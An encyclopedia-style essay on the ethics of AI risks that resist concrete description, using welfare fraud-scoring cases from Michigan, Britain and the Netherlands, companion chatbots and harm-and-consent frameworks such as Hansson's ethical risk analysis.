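# Judging the ethics of AI risks that are hard to describe concretely

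## What makes an AI risk hard to describe concretely?

Applied ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that judges particular practices, such as a medical procedure, a business method or a type of weapon. Its practitioners commonly begin by describing what people do, whom it hurts, whom it helps and who agreed to it. Some effects of artificial intelligence (AI) can be described this way briefly and completely, but descriptions of others leave gaps that careful wording cannot fill.

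According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, philosophers in this field try to move "from vague fears to well-understood problems" and to dispel unfounded fears. The entry's examples suggest that vagueness alone does not show whether a fear is unfounded. People once worried that trains were too fast for souls and that telephones would destroy personal communication, but they also worried that cars would change towns, which did happen.

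### Three cases

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used a computer system called MiDAS to charge more than 40,000 people with fraud. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) describes how the software spread a claimant's earnings for a quarter evenly over its weeks, so that a person who had truthfully reported no pay for one week seemed to have hidden some. It then posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account, with ten days to answer. Many of these people no longer drew benefits and had no reason to check the account, and the agency did not alert them by letter or email. If they didn't answer, the system recorded fraud. The agency demanded up to four times the original benefit, plus interest, and took the money from wages and tax refunds. Auditors later reviewed more than 22,000 of the findings and judged that 93 percent involved no fraud.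 Even in this well-documented case, the number of bankruptcies is unclear. Gilman gives it as more than a thousand in one passage and more than 11,000 in another, but readers can see what went wrong without knowing the right figure.

In a British example, Simon Pilbrow of Staines-upon-Thames took his family to Vienna for five days in 2023. The tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), later wrote that it had no record of his return and had stopped his Child Benefit, a payment to parents, according to the news site The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*. HMRC had compared its files with government travel records. This data matching involves no AI, but it led to the same kind of wrong. HMRC suspended 23,794 claims at first and by April 2026 had confirmed 59 percent of them as eligible, according to *HMRC must apply lessons from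 innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending. Both episodes are examples of automated fraud scoring of welfare claimants, in which an agency lets software pick out the claims that look suspicious. Each has an identifiable victim, a date, an agency that acted and a financial loss.

Companion chatbots, which people talk to regularly as they might to a friend, a partner or a counsellor, are harder to write about in this way. Suppose that a large part of a society comes to confide in them. If one user came to grief after bad advice, a reporter could describe that as an event. But even if that never happened, people might still lose something by bringing their troubles to a company's product rather than to each other. That change would have no particular date, nobody would be in Pilbrow's position, and many users would say that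 they had gained.

Some companies are trying to build AI systems more capable than people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on AI describes the classic worry about such systems in two steps. First, AI development reaches systems that surpass human intelligence, after which its course escapes human control and becomes hard to predict. Second, massive harm, perhaps human extinction, has a significant probability. The outcome is easy to name and everyone would be a victim, but nobody can say which system would do what, and when, to bring it about.

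The same entry uses "problem for ethics" only for cases in which it is unclear what would be right, which excludes plain wrongs such as fraud and murder. By that standard, the treatment of Michigan's claimants is hardly a problem for ethics, because a full description is enough to condemn it. Fraud scoring does raise such a problem, because it is unclear how many false suspicions a real saving can justify. HMRC calculated that its first rollout saved £60 million.

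### Harm, risk, uncertainty and consent

Philosophers usually define harm by comparison. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh calls the counterfactual account the most prominent of these comparative accounts. On this account, an event harms a person if and only if that person would have been better off without it. Stopping Pilbrow's benefit harmed him because he would otherwise have had the money. Unruh also separates harm in one respect from harm overall. A footballer who twists her ankle while scoring an important goal may be better off overall because of her bonus, but the ankle injury is still a harm. Similarly, a chatbot user could gain comfort every evening but lose practice at friendship.

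The comparison assumes there is a fact about what would otherwise have happened, and some philosophers doubt that there always is one. Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, argue that the account runs into difficulty if physical processes involve chance. Adam Wingårdh, a doctoral student at the London School of Economics (LSE), goes further, holding in the abstract printed in LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) that in most standard cases of harm it is neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off without the harm. This objection causes little trouble in the Michigan case, where almost any plausible course of events without the charge leaves the claimant richer. The plausible alternatives to a chatbot vary more. Without it, a lonely person might have phoned a sister or sat alone.

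In everyday speech, a risk is a situation in which something bad may or may not happen, and "AI risk" has this loose sense. Decision theorists use the word more strictly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), they call a decision one "under risk" when the probabilities are available, as in a bet on a fair die, and one "under uncertainty" when the probabilities are missing or only partly available, as with the failure rate of a new type of component. With AI, the list of possible outcomes may also be incomplete, which is a deeper kind of uncertainty. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) adds that almost every decision outside textbook examples with dice and coins is made under uncertainty, and that describing one as a decision under risk simplifies it.

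Informed consent is voluntary agreement by a competent person who understands what they are agreeing to, as when a patient accepts an operation after the surgeon has explained it. Nobody could demand it from everyone for every small danger because, as Hansson observes, each resident of a town could then veto every driver in it.

A concrete description gives, in plain words, who does what to whom, by what steps and with what result. An example is "the agency averaged her pay, treated her silence as guilt and seized her tax refund". By contrast, "AI is eroding human connection" has no agent, no steps and no result that anyone could check.

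### Five reasons why description fails

People may agree on every fact about an effect and still dispute its value. Take a widower who talks to a chatbot every evening and says that it helps. One observer sees relief from loneliness, and another sees a man who has stopped looking for company. A fuller account of his evenings would not settle their quarrel, because they differ over what friendship is for. (Philosophers of technology call an effect hard if it is measurable, plainly bad and directly due to the technology, and soft if it fails any of these tests.)

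An effect may also be spread so thinly over people and years that it can't be seen in any one person's life. *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* (O’Sullivan, 2026) describes hiring software that marks applicants down for gaps in employment or for their postcode. A rejected applicant isn't told why, and might have been rejected anyway. Hansson uses a toxicology example to show how the victims of a harm can become hard to identify. In it, a thousand people are exposed to each of three chemicals, and each chemical causes about five extra cancers.

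- Substance A causes a liver cancer that almost nobody gets otherwise, so doctors can identify every victim.
- Substance B raises the rate of leukaemia from 1.0 to 1.5 percent. Statisticians can detect the rise, but nobody can find out which patients owe their illness to the substance.
- Substance C raises the rate of lung cancer from 10.0 to 10.5 percent, and the rise disappears among random variations.

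The number of extra patients is the same in each case. The false charges in Michigan resemble the harm from substance A, while the harm from biased hiring software resembles that from substance B at best.

Sometimes an AI risk is hard to describe because we lack a concept for the wrong involved. Software can infer facts about people's states of mind from their behaviour online, including facts that they have told nobody or have not noticed themselves. The older words for a breach of privacy fit badly because no one has opened a letter or betrayed a confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on AI mentions calls to protect "derived data", a fairly new term that partly fills the gap. Gilman describes a related difficulty that privacy lawyers call the "dead body" problem. They struggle to point to the injury when someone loses privacy, and so fail to persuade courts and legislators.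 Her answer is to trace what happens to the data. Vendors of fraud detection software draw partly on personal information that companies gathered without people's knowledge, and a false accusation is an injury that a court can recognise. At least some of these wrongs can therefore be described concretely after enough investigation.

Nobody knows how systems more capable than people might cause a disaster. A worried engineer might mention a manufactured disease or a disabled power grid, but any such answer is a guess, and a critic who shows that one route wouldn't work hasn't ruled out the others. According to the encyclopedia entry, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that people who dismiss the danger are telling equally speculative "survival stories". This reply makes the two sides equal in their lack of detail, but it gives no reason to think disaster is likely.

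Last, an effect may change the standards by which people judge it, which philosophers call technomoral change. The entry quotes a remark from 2016 that the mass of collected data contains "a frighteningly complete picture of us", and comments that the remark already seems trivial. That could be because everyone now knows about the picture, or because people have stopped minding it. In the second case, their standards have changed even though the data collection has, if anything, grown. Chatbots might likewise change the standards for friendship, since people who grow up with a listener that never tires could come to regard ordinary human impatience as a defect.

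Fraud scoring can raise several of these difficulties at once. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine learning model that selects claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for review by staff. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the research group Administrative Fairness Lab found that only 21 percent of reviews identify a payment error. In the rest, claimants answer intrusive questions and their payments stay the same. Officials and campaigners can disagree about whether this is a harm, and the strain is small for each person but spread across a great many people. According to a 2024 Guardian report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, more than 200,000 people were wrongly investigated under an earlier housing benefit algorithm.

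### Unlikely, distant and complicated risks

A risk can be very improbable and still easy to describe. Hansson considers a choice between a 0.001 probability of an event that kills fifty people and a 0.1 probability of an event that kills one. An analyst can compare the expected deaths, which are 0.05 and 0.1. Hansson doubts that this comparison should always decide such a choice, but the low probability doesn't make it less clear what the event would be. A slow change in how people make friends, by contrast, may be quite probable but hard to describe.

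How far off a risk is in time is also separate from how hard it is to describe. A smoker may fall ill decades after the first cigarette, yet doctors know the cause, the diseases and the approximate odds. If a superhuman AI system were due next year, it would be no clearer how it would cause a catastrophe.

Technical complexity mostly affects who can describe a risk. MiDAS ran on records that the agency had converted badly from a thirty-year-old system, and lawyers and journalists needed years to expose its faults. Yet its arithmetic error can be described in one sentence about averaged pay. HMRC's error is just as easy to describe once someone has found it. The travel records included airline bookings that families had never used, including one family whose child had a seizure at departure, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*.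 Secrecy has a similar effect. The Department for Work and Pensions keeps some of its model's criteria confidential, so officials can describe them but claimants cannot.

Some systems are too complicated for anyone to predict in detail, but we may still be able to describe them soundly in general terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk gives climate change as an example: many details are unknown, but the major causes and mechanisms and the overall nature of the danger are beyond reasonable doubt. The worry about superhuman AI is less well established because people dispute the mechanism itself.

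### Vagueness in the world, in knowledge and in speech

A statement about AI may be vague only because the speaker was careless, in which case clearer writing is enough to fix it. In 2019 the United Nations Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty warned of a "digital dystopia" in welfare. A reader learns little from that phrase alone, but Gilman, who quotes it, goes on to describe what happened in Michigan step by step.

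In other cases, there is a fact that people do not know. The encyclopedia's entry on risk gives the example of someone who cannot tell whether a grass snake is poisonous. She is uncertain, although the snake has no poison and so poses no risk of poisoning. A book about snakes would help her, but better prose would not. Some facts cannot be measured at all. Hansson notes that elementary physics guarantees that pouring a little hot water into a lake warms it, though no instrument could distinguish the change from random variation.

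A risk may also be hard to describe concretely because there is no fact about exactly where it begins. Spending one evening a week with a chatbot does not make a person dependent on it, and spending seven might, but no particular number seems to mark the border. Some philosophers think words like "dependent" have sharp borders that nobody can discover, so on their view we still lack knowledge of a fact. Others think the border itself is blurred. A regulator could still set a limit of ten hours a week, and might have good reasons to, but would be making a rule rather than discovering where dependence begins.

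A single sentence, such as "chatbots are making us lonelier", can be vague in all three ways. The speaker can make it less vague by naming a group of people and a measure of loneliness. Researchers can reduce the vagueness further by comparing people who have a chatbot with similar people who do not. But once nearly everyone confides in chatbots, researchers will have no unaffected group left to compare, and if Wingårdh is right, there may be no determinate answer to how lonely a given person would have been without them, however precisely the claim is worded.

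## How do ethicists reduce a practice to harms and consent?

Harm-and-consent analysis means asking who is hurt by a practice, who gains from it and who agreed to it. Nobody designed it as a single method. Political philosophers worked out what should count as a harm, mostly while arguing about the limits of the law. Ethicists who study risk later turned such ideas into a checklist that officials or engineers could use.

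### Harm to others

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) argues that society may use force or the pressure of public opinion on someone against his will only "to prevent harm to others", and that his own good is not reason enough. On this view, a man may write in a newspaper that corn dealers starve the poor, but the law may punish him for shouting it to an angry mob outside a dealer's house, because there it is likely to get someone hurt.

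This harm principle does not define harm. If a new bakery takes half the customers of an older one, the older baker is worse off, but hardly anyone would treat that as a crime. In *Harm to Others* (1984), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg counts an act as harm only if it sets back someone's interests and also wrongs that person, which means violating their rights without justification or excuse. Nobody has wronged the older baker, so his loss is not harm in this sense. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), who write about the ethical risks of AI, mention the opposite case of a reckless driver who hits nobody and damages nothing, and so may have done wrong without doing harm.

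Consent matters because Feinberg counts a setback as a harm only if it wrongs someone. He relied on an old legal maxim that nobody wrongs a person by doing what she has freely agreed to. A boxer who loses a tooth in a fair match has suffered a setback, but his opponent has not wronged him. Feinberg also held that the graver a possible harm is, the less probable it needs to be before the state may step in, though the usefulness of the risky activity weighs against intervention.

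*Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists* reports that Beauchamp and Childress, who wrote a standard textbook of medical ethics, also define harm as a setback to interests, particularly in life, health and welfare. They add that values determine what counts as a harm and how serious it is. For example, a surgeon may know that one patient in fifty loses the top of her vocal range after an operation, but how bad that is depends partly on whether the patient sings.

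Mill and Feinberg asked when the law may interfere. An ethicist judging a practice usually asks whether it is wrong, which can be a different question. For example, a man who never calls his lonely father may be behaving badly, even though no law should require him to call.

### Plain words

Nobody can test a practice for harm and consent without knowing what it consists of, and official language often obscures that. In *Politics and the English Language* (1946), George Orwell complained that officials used "pacification" to describe bombing undefended villages from the air, driving the inhabitants into the countryside and setting fire to their huts. The word allowed people to mention these things without picturing them. Orwell also disliked loaded words. He thought "fascism" had come to mean little more than something the speaker disapproved of.

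Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and reasoning, turned a similar idea into an exercise in *Taboo Your Words* (2008), a blog post named after a party game in which players describe a thing without using the obvious words for it. Two people argue over whether a tree makes a sound when it falls in a deserted forest. When they give up the word "sound", one says that the tree makes the air vibrate, the other says that nobody has the experience of hearing it, and they find that they agree. The exercise is useful partly because it doesn't always end in agreement. The two observers of the widower and his chatbot could give up the word "company" and still disagree.

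An ethicist who wants a concrete description replaces a trade's jargon with a plain account of who does what to whom. For example, "the platform optimises engagement" could become "the company shows each user whatever has kept similar users looking at the screen longest, and sells advertisers the time". The second description mentions the people affected, so a reader can ask whether they would mind.

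Sentences that don't say who acts need the most rewriting. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety principles require that "all practical efforts must be made" to prevent nuclear accidents. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand (2026), in *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors*, rewrite this so that the duty falls primarily on businesses, in cooperation with the government. They also rewrite the principle that a nuclear facility must yield "an overall benefit", so that the benefit must go to people who live near the facility and bear its risk.

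Plain descriptions can also mislead. "A man with a knife cut open an unconscious woman" accurately describes an appendix operation, but it leaves out that she consented and would probably have died otherwise. A concrete description has to state the benefits and the consent as plainly as the injury, or it becomes another kind of loaded language. Experiments are needed to find out whether such descriptions lead people to better judgements.

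### Three parties and seven questions

In 2007 the philosophers Hélène Hermansson and Sven Ove Hansson proposed a model for analysing risks ethically and tried it out on examples from the railways. It has three roles. The risk-exposed are the people who may suffer the harm, the beneficiaries gain from the risk, and the decision-makers determine whether and how anyone runs it. One person can hold several roles, and somebody who climbs a cliff alone for pleasure holds all three. An analyst who has filled in the roles then asks seven questions, which Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand restate and explain:

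1. How much do the risk-exposed gain from being exposed?
2. Is the distribution of risks and benefits fair?
3. Could redistribution or compensation make it less unfair?
4. How far do the people who run the risk decide on it themselves?
5. Can they get all the relevant information about it?
6. Are there people at risk whom nobody can inform or include in the decision?
7. Does the decision-maker gain from other people's exposure?

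Compensating people for a risk can come close to bribing them, so a community may prefer something in kind, such as a clinic, to cash. People can have a partial say in a risk, as when a town votes for one type of power station over another. Information about a risk is relevant if knowing it would affect what someone does. Some people, such as future generations, cannot be informed at all. A decision-maker who profits from other people's danger may lose the public's trust, even if the decision was sound.

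None of the seven questions requires a probability, so an analyst can use them when nobody has a reliable estimate of the danger. This makes them attractive for new technologies. They do require a view of fairness, which Hermansson and Hansson leave the analyst to supply. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand take theirs from the economist Amartya Sen, who judges distributions by what they enable people to do with their lives. Someone with a different theory of fairness could answer the same questions and reach a different verdict.

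Fairness also depends on whose gains may make up for whose losses. Conventional risk analysis adds up everyone's risks and benefits, so small gains to a great many people can outweigh a disaster for a few. Committees that review clinical trials are stricter and look for benefits to each participant that outweigh that participant's own risk. Hansson takes a position between these two, and *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that can make viruses more dangerous, quotes it with approval. In this view, everyone has a presumptive right not to be exposed to risk, which others may override only if the exposure belongs to "an equitable system for risk-taking" that works to the exposed person's advantage. Under this rule, the residents of a town need no veto over each other's driving. A benefit claimant might similarly accept fraud checks if the checks kept the benefit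 affordable and officials held everyone to the same standard.

### Suspect combinations of roles

Hansson's (2018) *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* divides the analysis into three steps. The analyst first identifies the people concerned and sorts them into the three roles. She then classifies the roles in more detail and looks for ethically problematic combinations. Finally, she considers whether the benefits to each individual outweigh the risks, how risks and benefits are distributed across the group, whether anyone's rights are at stake, and who has power over whom. At this stage she also considers experts and journalists, who take no part in the risk but influence what others know about it. Hansson intends the procedure to supplement an ordinary analysis of probabilities and severities.

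*Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the second step. It examines rollups, which are cryptocurrency services that process transactions cheaply outside the main Ethereum network and then record the results on it. The paper treats two situations as problematic. In the first, somebody makes the decisions and benefits from them but bears little of the risk, like an operator who collects fees and can alter the software that holds customers' money. In the second, somebody bears risk without benefiting or having a say, like a customer who cannot withdraw her money after the operator's system has failed.

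Ethicists also scrutinise two milder combinations. In the first, people only benefit, such as contractors who get a fee for each job and lose nothing if the service fails. In the second, customers are exposed and benefit but have no say. They may be getting a good bargain, but somebody else has made the decision for them. A customer who gains only one slightly cheaper payment, and could lose everything she has moved onto the service, is close to being exposed with no benefit or say at all.

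Ishmaev and colleagues surveyed 129 projects and found that in 111 of them, or 86 percent, operators could change the software instantly, without giving customers time to withdraw their money first. This hazard hardly appeared in a list of 32 past incidents, most of which were outages and similar disruptions. They still gave it high priority because the losses could be very large and customers would have no way out. So an ethicist can object to an arrangement before it has hurt anyone, which is much easier here because engineers know exactly how the money would go missing.

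The roles can be harder to identify with AI, because a developer, a company that uses the product and a regulator may all make decisions about the same system. Douglas and colleagues sort the possibilities using a scheme by the philosopher Jonathan Wolff, which has four patterns besides the solitary climber.

| Pattern | Who decides, who gains and who is exposed | Example from Douglas and colleagues |
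|---|---|---|
| Paternalist | One party decides; another gains and is exposed | A developer's AI designs a surgical tool for a patient |
| Guarantor | One party decides and is exposed; another gains | Microsoft promises to pay users' legal costs if work made with its AI tools infringes copyright |
| Negative externality | One party decides and gains; another is exposed | The same developer gains while a 3D-printing workshop may produce a flawed design |
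| Adjudicatory | One party decides, a second gains and a third is exposed | A regulator decides on an AI system that benefits some people and endangers others |

In each pattern, somebody depends on the decision-maker. Douglas and colleagues think this dependence becomes domination if no effective rule or procedure limits what the decision-maker can impose. Their example is a company that tests driverless taxis in a suburb. The passengers depend on the company, but they chose the ride and the company is accountable to them. Other people on the road didn't choose to be involved, and apart from the limits in traffic law, they can do little except campaign for a ban. A count of expected injuries would miss this difference, because it could be the same for a passenger and a cyclist.

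### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Parents in the Netherlands can claim an allowance towards childcare costs, which the tax administration pays in advance. From 2013 the administration used what it called a risk classification model to score applications, and staff examined those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), lack of Dutch nationality counted as a risk factor in the model, and staff did not learn why a file had received a high score. A parent who could not prove that she had paid her own small share of the costs often had to repay the whole year's allowance. Some families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros.

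In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called what had happened an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month. Officials at first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected. By 2025 the compensation agency had recognised more than 40,000, each entitled to at least €30,000. The Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in 2021 for using nationality data in unlawful and discriminatory ways, and €3.7 million in 2022 for keeping an illegal blacklist of suspected fraudsters.

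An analyst who had put the seven questions to the administration while the model was running would have found that parents benefited from the scheme as a whole, since the allowance let many of them go out to work. But honest parents gained very little from the checks beyond what every taxpayer gains when the state catches a cheat. The risk of a false suspicion fell more heavily on people without Dutch nationality. Families on low incomes received the largest allowances, so they had the most to repay and the least money to repay it with. It is hard to think of a theory of fairness that would approve of distributing the benefits and burdens this way.

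Officials could easily have made the distribution much less unfair by checking a random sample, or by asking parents to return only the money they couldn't account for. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, when it abandoned it. Compensation came years later, after some parents had lost homes, jobs or marriages.

Parents chose to apply, but they had no say in how officials would score them or what would happen if a receipt was missing. They could avoid the risk only by giving up the allowance, which for many would have meant giving up work. They also could not get the relevant information. Some who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. Their children bore the consequences too, and some were too young to consent.

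The last question, whether the decision-maker gains, may be the most revealing. Amnesty reports that the administration had to recover at least as much money as it spent on fighting fraud, so every parent it forced to repay helped justify the unit that had pursued her. None of this requires knowing how the model computed its scores.

The phrase "risk classification" also hid the risk to the parent. The "risk" it referred to was that the state might overpay, and the parent counted only as a source of that risk. In the three-party model, she is the person exposed. A plain account would be something like "the tax office counted a foreign passport against parents who asked for help with childcare, and demanded a year's money back if they could not prove a small payment". An official might have hesitated to sign a memo worded that way.

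The plain account also shows that the software was only part of the problem. The software selected whose papers to examine, but people wrote and enforced the repayment rule, which could ruin a family however officials had found its file. Under the same rule, a fairer model would still have led to families being ruined, though they would have been a more representative group.

More than a thousand children of affected parents went into care, and many people blamed the scandal. In 2022, Statistics Netherlands compared these families with similar ones and found that, on average, the affair had not made child protection measures more likely. It may still have broken up particular families. Even in this exhaustively investigated case, people can identify the victims and the harm but remain unsure whether the scandal caused it.

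### Lists of AI harms

The three-party model takes one practice at a time. To compare thousands of AI systems, researchers have built taxonomies, which are organised lists of the ways these systems can hurt people. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published one in 2023 for coding reports of AI incidents. Its coders look for an identifiable entity that was harmed and a direct link between the harm and an AI system's behaviour. They call harm tangible if an observer could verify it, as with an injury or lost money, and intangible if it has no material effect that anyone could observe directly, as with a breach of privacy. They also separate harm that has occurred from harm that might occur. This method is very close to asking for a concrete description and then recording which parts are present.

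Renee Shelby and colleagues reviewed 172 works for *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2023) and identified five categories of harm. Representational harms are demeaning or stereotyped portrayals of a group. Allocative harms deprive people of things such as loans, jobs or benefits. Quality-of-service harms arise when a system works worse for some people than for others, as when speech software fails to understand an accent. Interpersonal harms, such as stalking with the help of technology, affect people's relationships, privacy or sense of control. Social system harms damage politics, culture or the environment. The Dutch model did allocative harm to the parents who lost their allowance. It also did representational harm by treating a foreign nationality as grounds for suspicion, even for parents whose claims went through.

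The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) combines such lists. It began in 2024 with 777 risks from 43 earlier classifications and has since more than doubled in size. It sorts the risks into seven domains, including privacy, misinformation and the relations between people and computers. It also records what causes each risk, whether the cause is deliberate, and whether the risk arises before or after the system's release. In the first version, 51 percent of the entries listed an AI system as the cause, and 34 percent listed a human. Entries of the first kind, like the statement "the model discriminated," may be accurate, but they do not identify a decision-maker to whom an ethicist could put the seventh question.

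The list with the most ambitious claims is HARM66+. Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, divide 66 types of harm into eleven categories, some covering individuals and others covering institutions, infrastructure and the natural world. They define harm as any adverse effect or damage to individuals, groups, systems or environments, intended or not. This is much wider than Feinberg's definition because it doesn't require wrongdoing, so the older baker would count as a victim. They tested the list against more than 1,500 recorded AI incidents and 16 works of science fiction, and report that every harm fit into it. They also asked whether removing each category would make some moral concern impossible to express, and judged that it would for all eleven.

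Such a list is useful to someone who might otherwise forget a type of harm, but its categories overlap, although Khan and Prithula aim to avoid this. Political oppression appears among both the harms to society and the harms to individuals, and "AI and Automation Harm" is a separate type in a list meant to cover the harms of AI.

Their statistical support is also weak. They rated how directly each of eleven ethical theories condemns each category, and report strong consensus on nine categories, with very small p-values. Their figures match a test of whether the average rating differs from zero. The table has no neutral ratings, so every rating is above zero and the test was almost certain to find a difference. The ratings are also interpretations of theories, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among people who answered independently.

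All these lists cover harm better than consent. HARM66+ has an entry for the loss of family and community bonds, where someone could file a worry about companion chatbots. But the entry would not record whether the users had agreed, what they gained, or who had decided to build a product that competes with their friends.

### Impacts as stand-ins for harm

Companies and governments increasingly use impact assessments to examine AI systems before or during use. An assessor lists the likely effects, measures or estimates them, and recommends changes. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), Jacob Metcalf and colleagues argue that assessors, companies, regulators and campaigners construct impacts together, rather than simply finding harms, so that they have something to measure and can hold somebody answerable for it. These impacts stand in for harms and may represent them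 poorly. For example, an engineer assessing a new runway can report the average noise in decibels, but that figure doesn't describe the harm to a family under the flight path whose baby wakes at five.

The Dutch case shows how badly this can go wrong. An assessor of the risk classification model might have reported the share of selected files in which staff found an irregularity. That figure could have been impressive, since a missing receipt counts as an irregularity, but it would not have measured the harm to a mother who had to repay a year's allowance because a receipt was missing.

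Defenders of assessment can answer that everyone who tries to prevent harm relies on indirect measures. A doctor treats high blood pressure, which the patient can't feel, to prevent a stroke. Before a system's release, an assessor has no harms to count and has to measure something that predicts them. Publishing the measure also lets critics challenge it. If the tax administration had announced that it would judge its model by the number of irregularities, somebody could have asked what happened to the families. Metcalf and colleagues don't oppose assessment, but they want the people a system affects to help decide what the assessor measures.

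The comparison with blood pressure only partly supports the defenders. Doctors trust blood pressure readings because researchers followed patients for decades and counted their strokes. Someone assessing a companion chatbot can count the hours of use or the messages that mention suicide, but she doesn't know what these numbers predict unless somebody has followed the users and recorded what happened to them.

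### What the method needs

To analyze a practice in terms of harm and consent, an analyst has to identify who decides on it, who gains from it and who is exposed to its risks. These parties can be large groups, but the roles are informative only if different parties fill them. If most people in a town confide in companion chatbots, nearly everyone fills all three roles, and only the company still has a suspect combination of them. Harm to a society as a whole therefore needs to be analyzed separately.

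The parties also have to agree roughly on what counts as a harm. Dutch parents and officials could disagree about who was cheating, but both understood that owing €40,000 was bad. If the widower denies that he has lost anything, an analyst who enters "social isolation" next to his name has taken a side in the dispute.

Unless a harm's causes can be traced, no one can tell which decision-maker should answer for it. CSET's coders include this requirement in their definition by looking for a direct link to an AI system. This helps keep their records accurate, but they are likely to miss harms that have many small causes.

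An analyst has to be able to foresee what kinds of outcomes are possible, but not necessarily how likely they are. Ishmaev and colleagues didn't know how likely an operator was to empty the accounts, but they could say what he would do and what the customers would lose. With a system more capable than people, an analyst gets stuck on the question about relevant information, because the developers can't pass on what they don't know.

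Finally, consent requires being able to refuse. Agreement counts for little if saying no is impossible or ruinous, as it was for a parent who could not work without the allowance. A patient can avoid the risks of an operation by declining it, and a passenger can avoid the risks of riding in a driverless taxi by not taking one. But a cyclist in the next lane can't opt out of the risks the taxi creates, and someone who wants no part in building superhuman AI is as exposed to its risks as the people building it.

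## Does describing a harm concretely improve moral judgement?

Researchers test whether concrete description improves moral judgement by measuring things that ought to go with good judgement, such as how many harms people think of beforehand, how much they care about them, and whether their probability estimates are consistent. They can't count how often people reach the right verdict, because there is no agreed set of correct moral answers to check against. Concrete descriptions help people think of harms, but can badly mislead them when they estimate probabilities.

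### Anticipating harms

Many people who build AI products don't think about harm unless something prompts them to. For *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten Google employees who write instructions for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually considered harms while writing, but none of the other six did.

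*AHA!* (2023), by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, was an early attempt to help. They combined common ways AI goes wrong with the people it might affect, and turned each combination into the beginning of a short story. For instance, a story might begin with hiring software rejecting a good applicant by mistake. Crowd workers and a language model then wrote the endings. This produced 4,113 descriptions of harms for five imagined products, and the crowd and the model together came up with a more varied set than either did alone.

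While someone writes instructions for a model, Farsight, software built by Wang and colleagues, displays news reports about similar products that went wrong. It also suggests uses, people affected and harms, which the writer can edit. To test it, Wang and colleagues asked 42 people to list the harms of an email summariser in ten minutes, without help. Each person then examined a different product with Farsight, a simpler version of Farsight or a written guide, before listing the harms of an article summariser, again without help. Those who had used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms on average than they had the first time, those who had used the simpler version listed 3.0 more, and those who had used the guide listed slightly fewer.

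A longer list may only contain more trivial or far-fetched harms. Seven raters, who didn't know which tool anyone had used, scored the harms for likelihood and severity, and the average scores did not change significantly. The extra harms may therefore have been as likely and severe as the earlier ones, but the raters barely agreed with each other. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With scores this noisy, a real increase or decrease could have gone undetected.

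Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, looked for ways to interest practitioners who consider responsible AI ("RAI") irrelevant to their work. They had a language model write stories, designed to be concrete, severe and surprising, about each participant's own product. In an example of this kind of story, maintenance software detects that hardly anyone uses a certain lift and keeps postponing its repairs. The lift then breaks down, and David, the only employee who depends on it, is trapped inside for hours.

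The 29 participants first looked for one kind of unfairness without stories, then looked for another kind using either the designed stories or plainer ones. The group that got the designed stories spent 5.4 minutes on the first task and 16.6 on the second, while the group that got plain stories spent 7.5 and 8.3. Readers of the designed stories also added an average of 1.4 new categories of harm, compared with 0.3 for the other group.

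Practice can't explain the gap between the groups, since both had already done one task. But the designed stories were more severe and surprising as well as more concrete, so nobody knows how much of the effect came from concreteness. The stories were also fictional. One participant, who worked on software that writes code, called a story possible but very implausible, then conceded that a model like his might well do worse on code with comments in languages other than English. It seems sensible to use an invented case as a reason to check a real product, as he did, but the story isn't evidence that such failures are common.

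*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) reports on ten workshops in which 54 people worked in teams to discuss the effects of either a companion chatbot or software that allocates donated kidneys. Some teams could ask an AI assistant for ideas, for help in grouping them and for reports of related incidents. With the chatbot, assisted teams listed 48 percent more impacts than the others, counting benefits and remedies as well as risks. The number of benefits more than doubled, from 29 to 68, while the number of risks rose by a fifth, from 80 to 96. Raters also judged the assisted teams' risks more plausible. With the kidney software, the quality hardly improved, perhaps because the teams didn't know enough about transplants to build on the suggestions.

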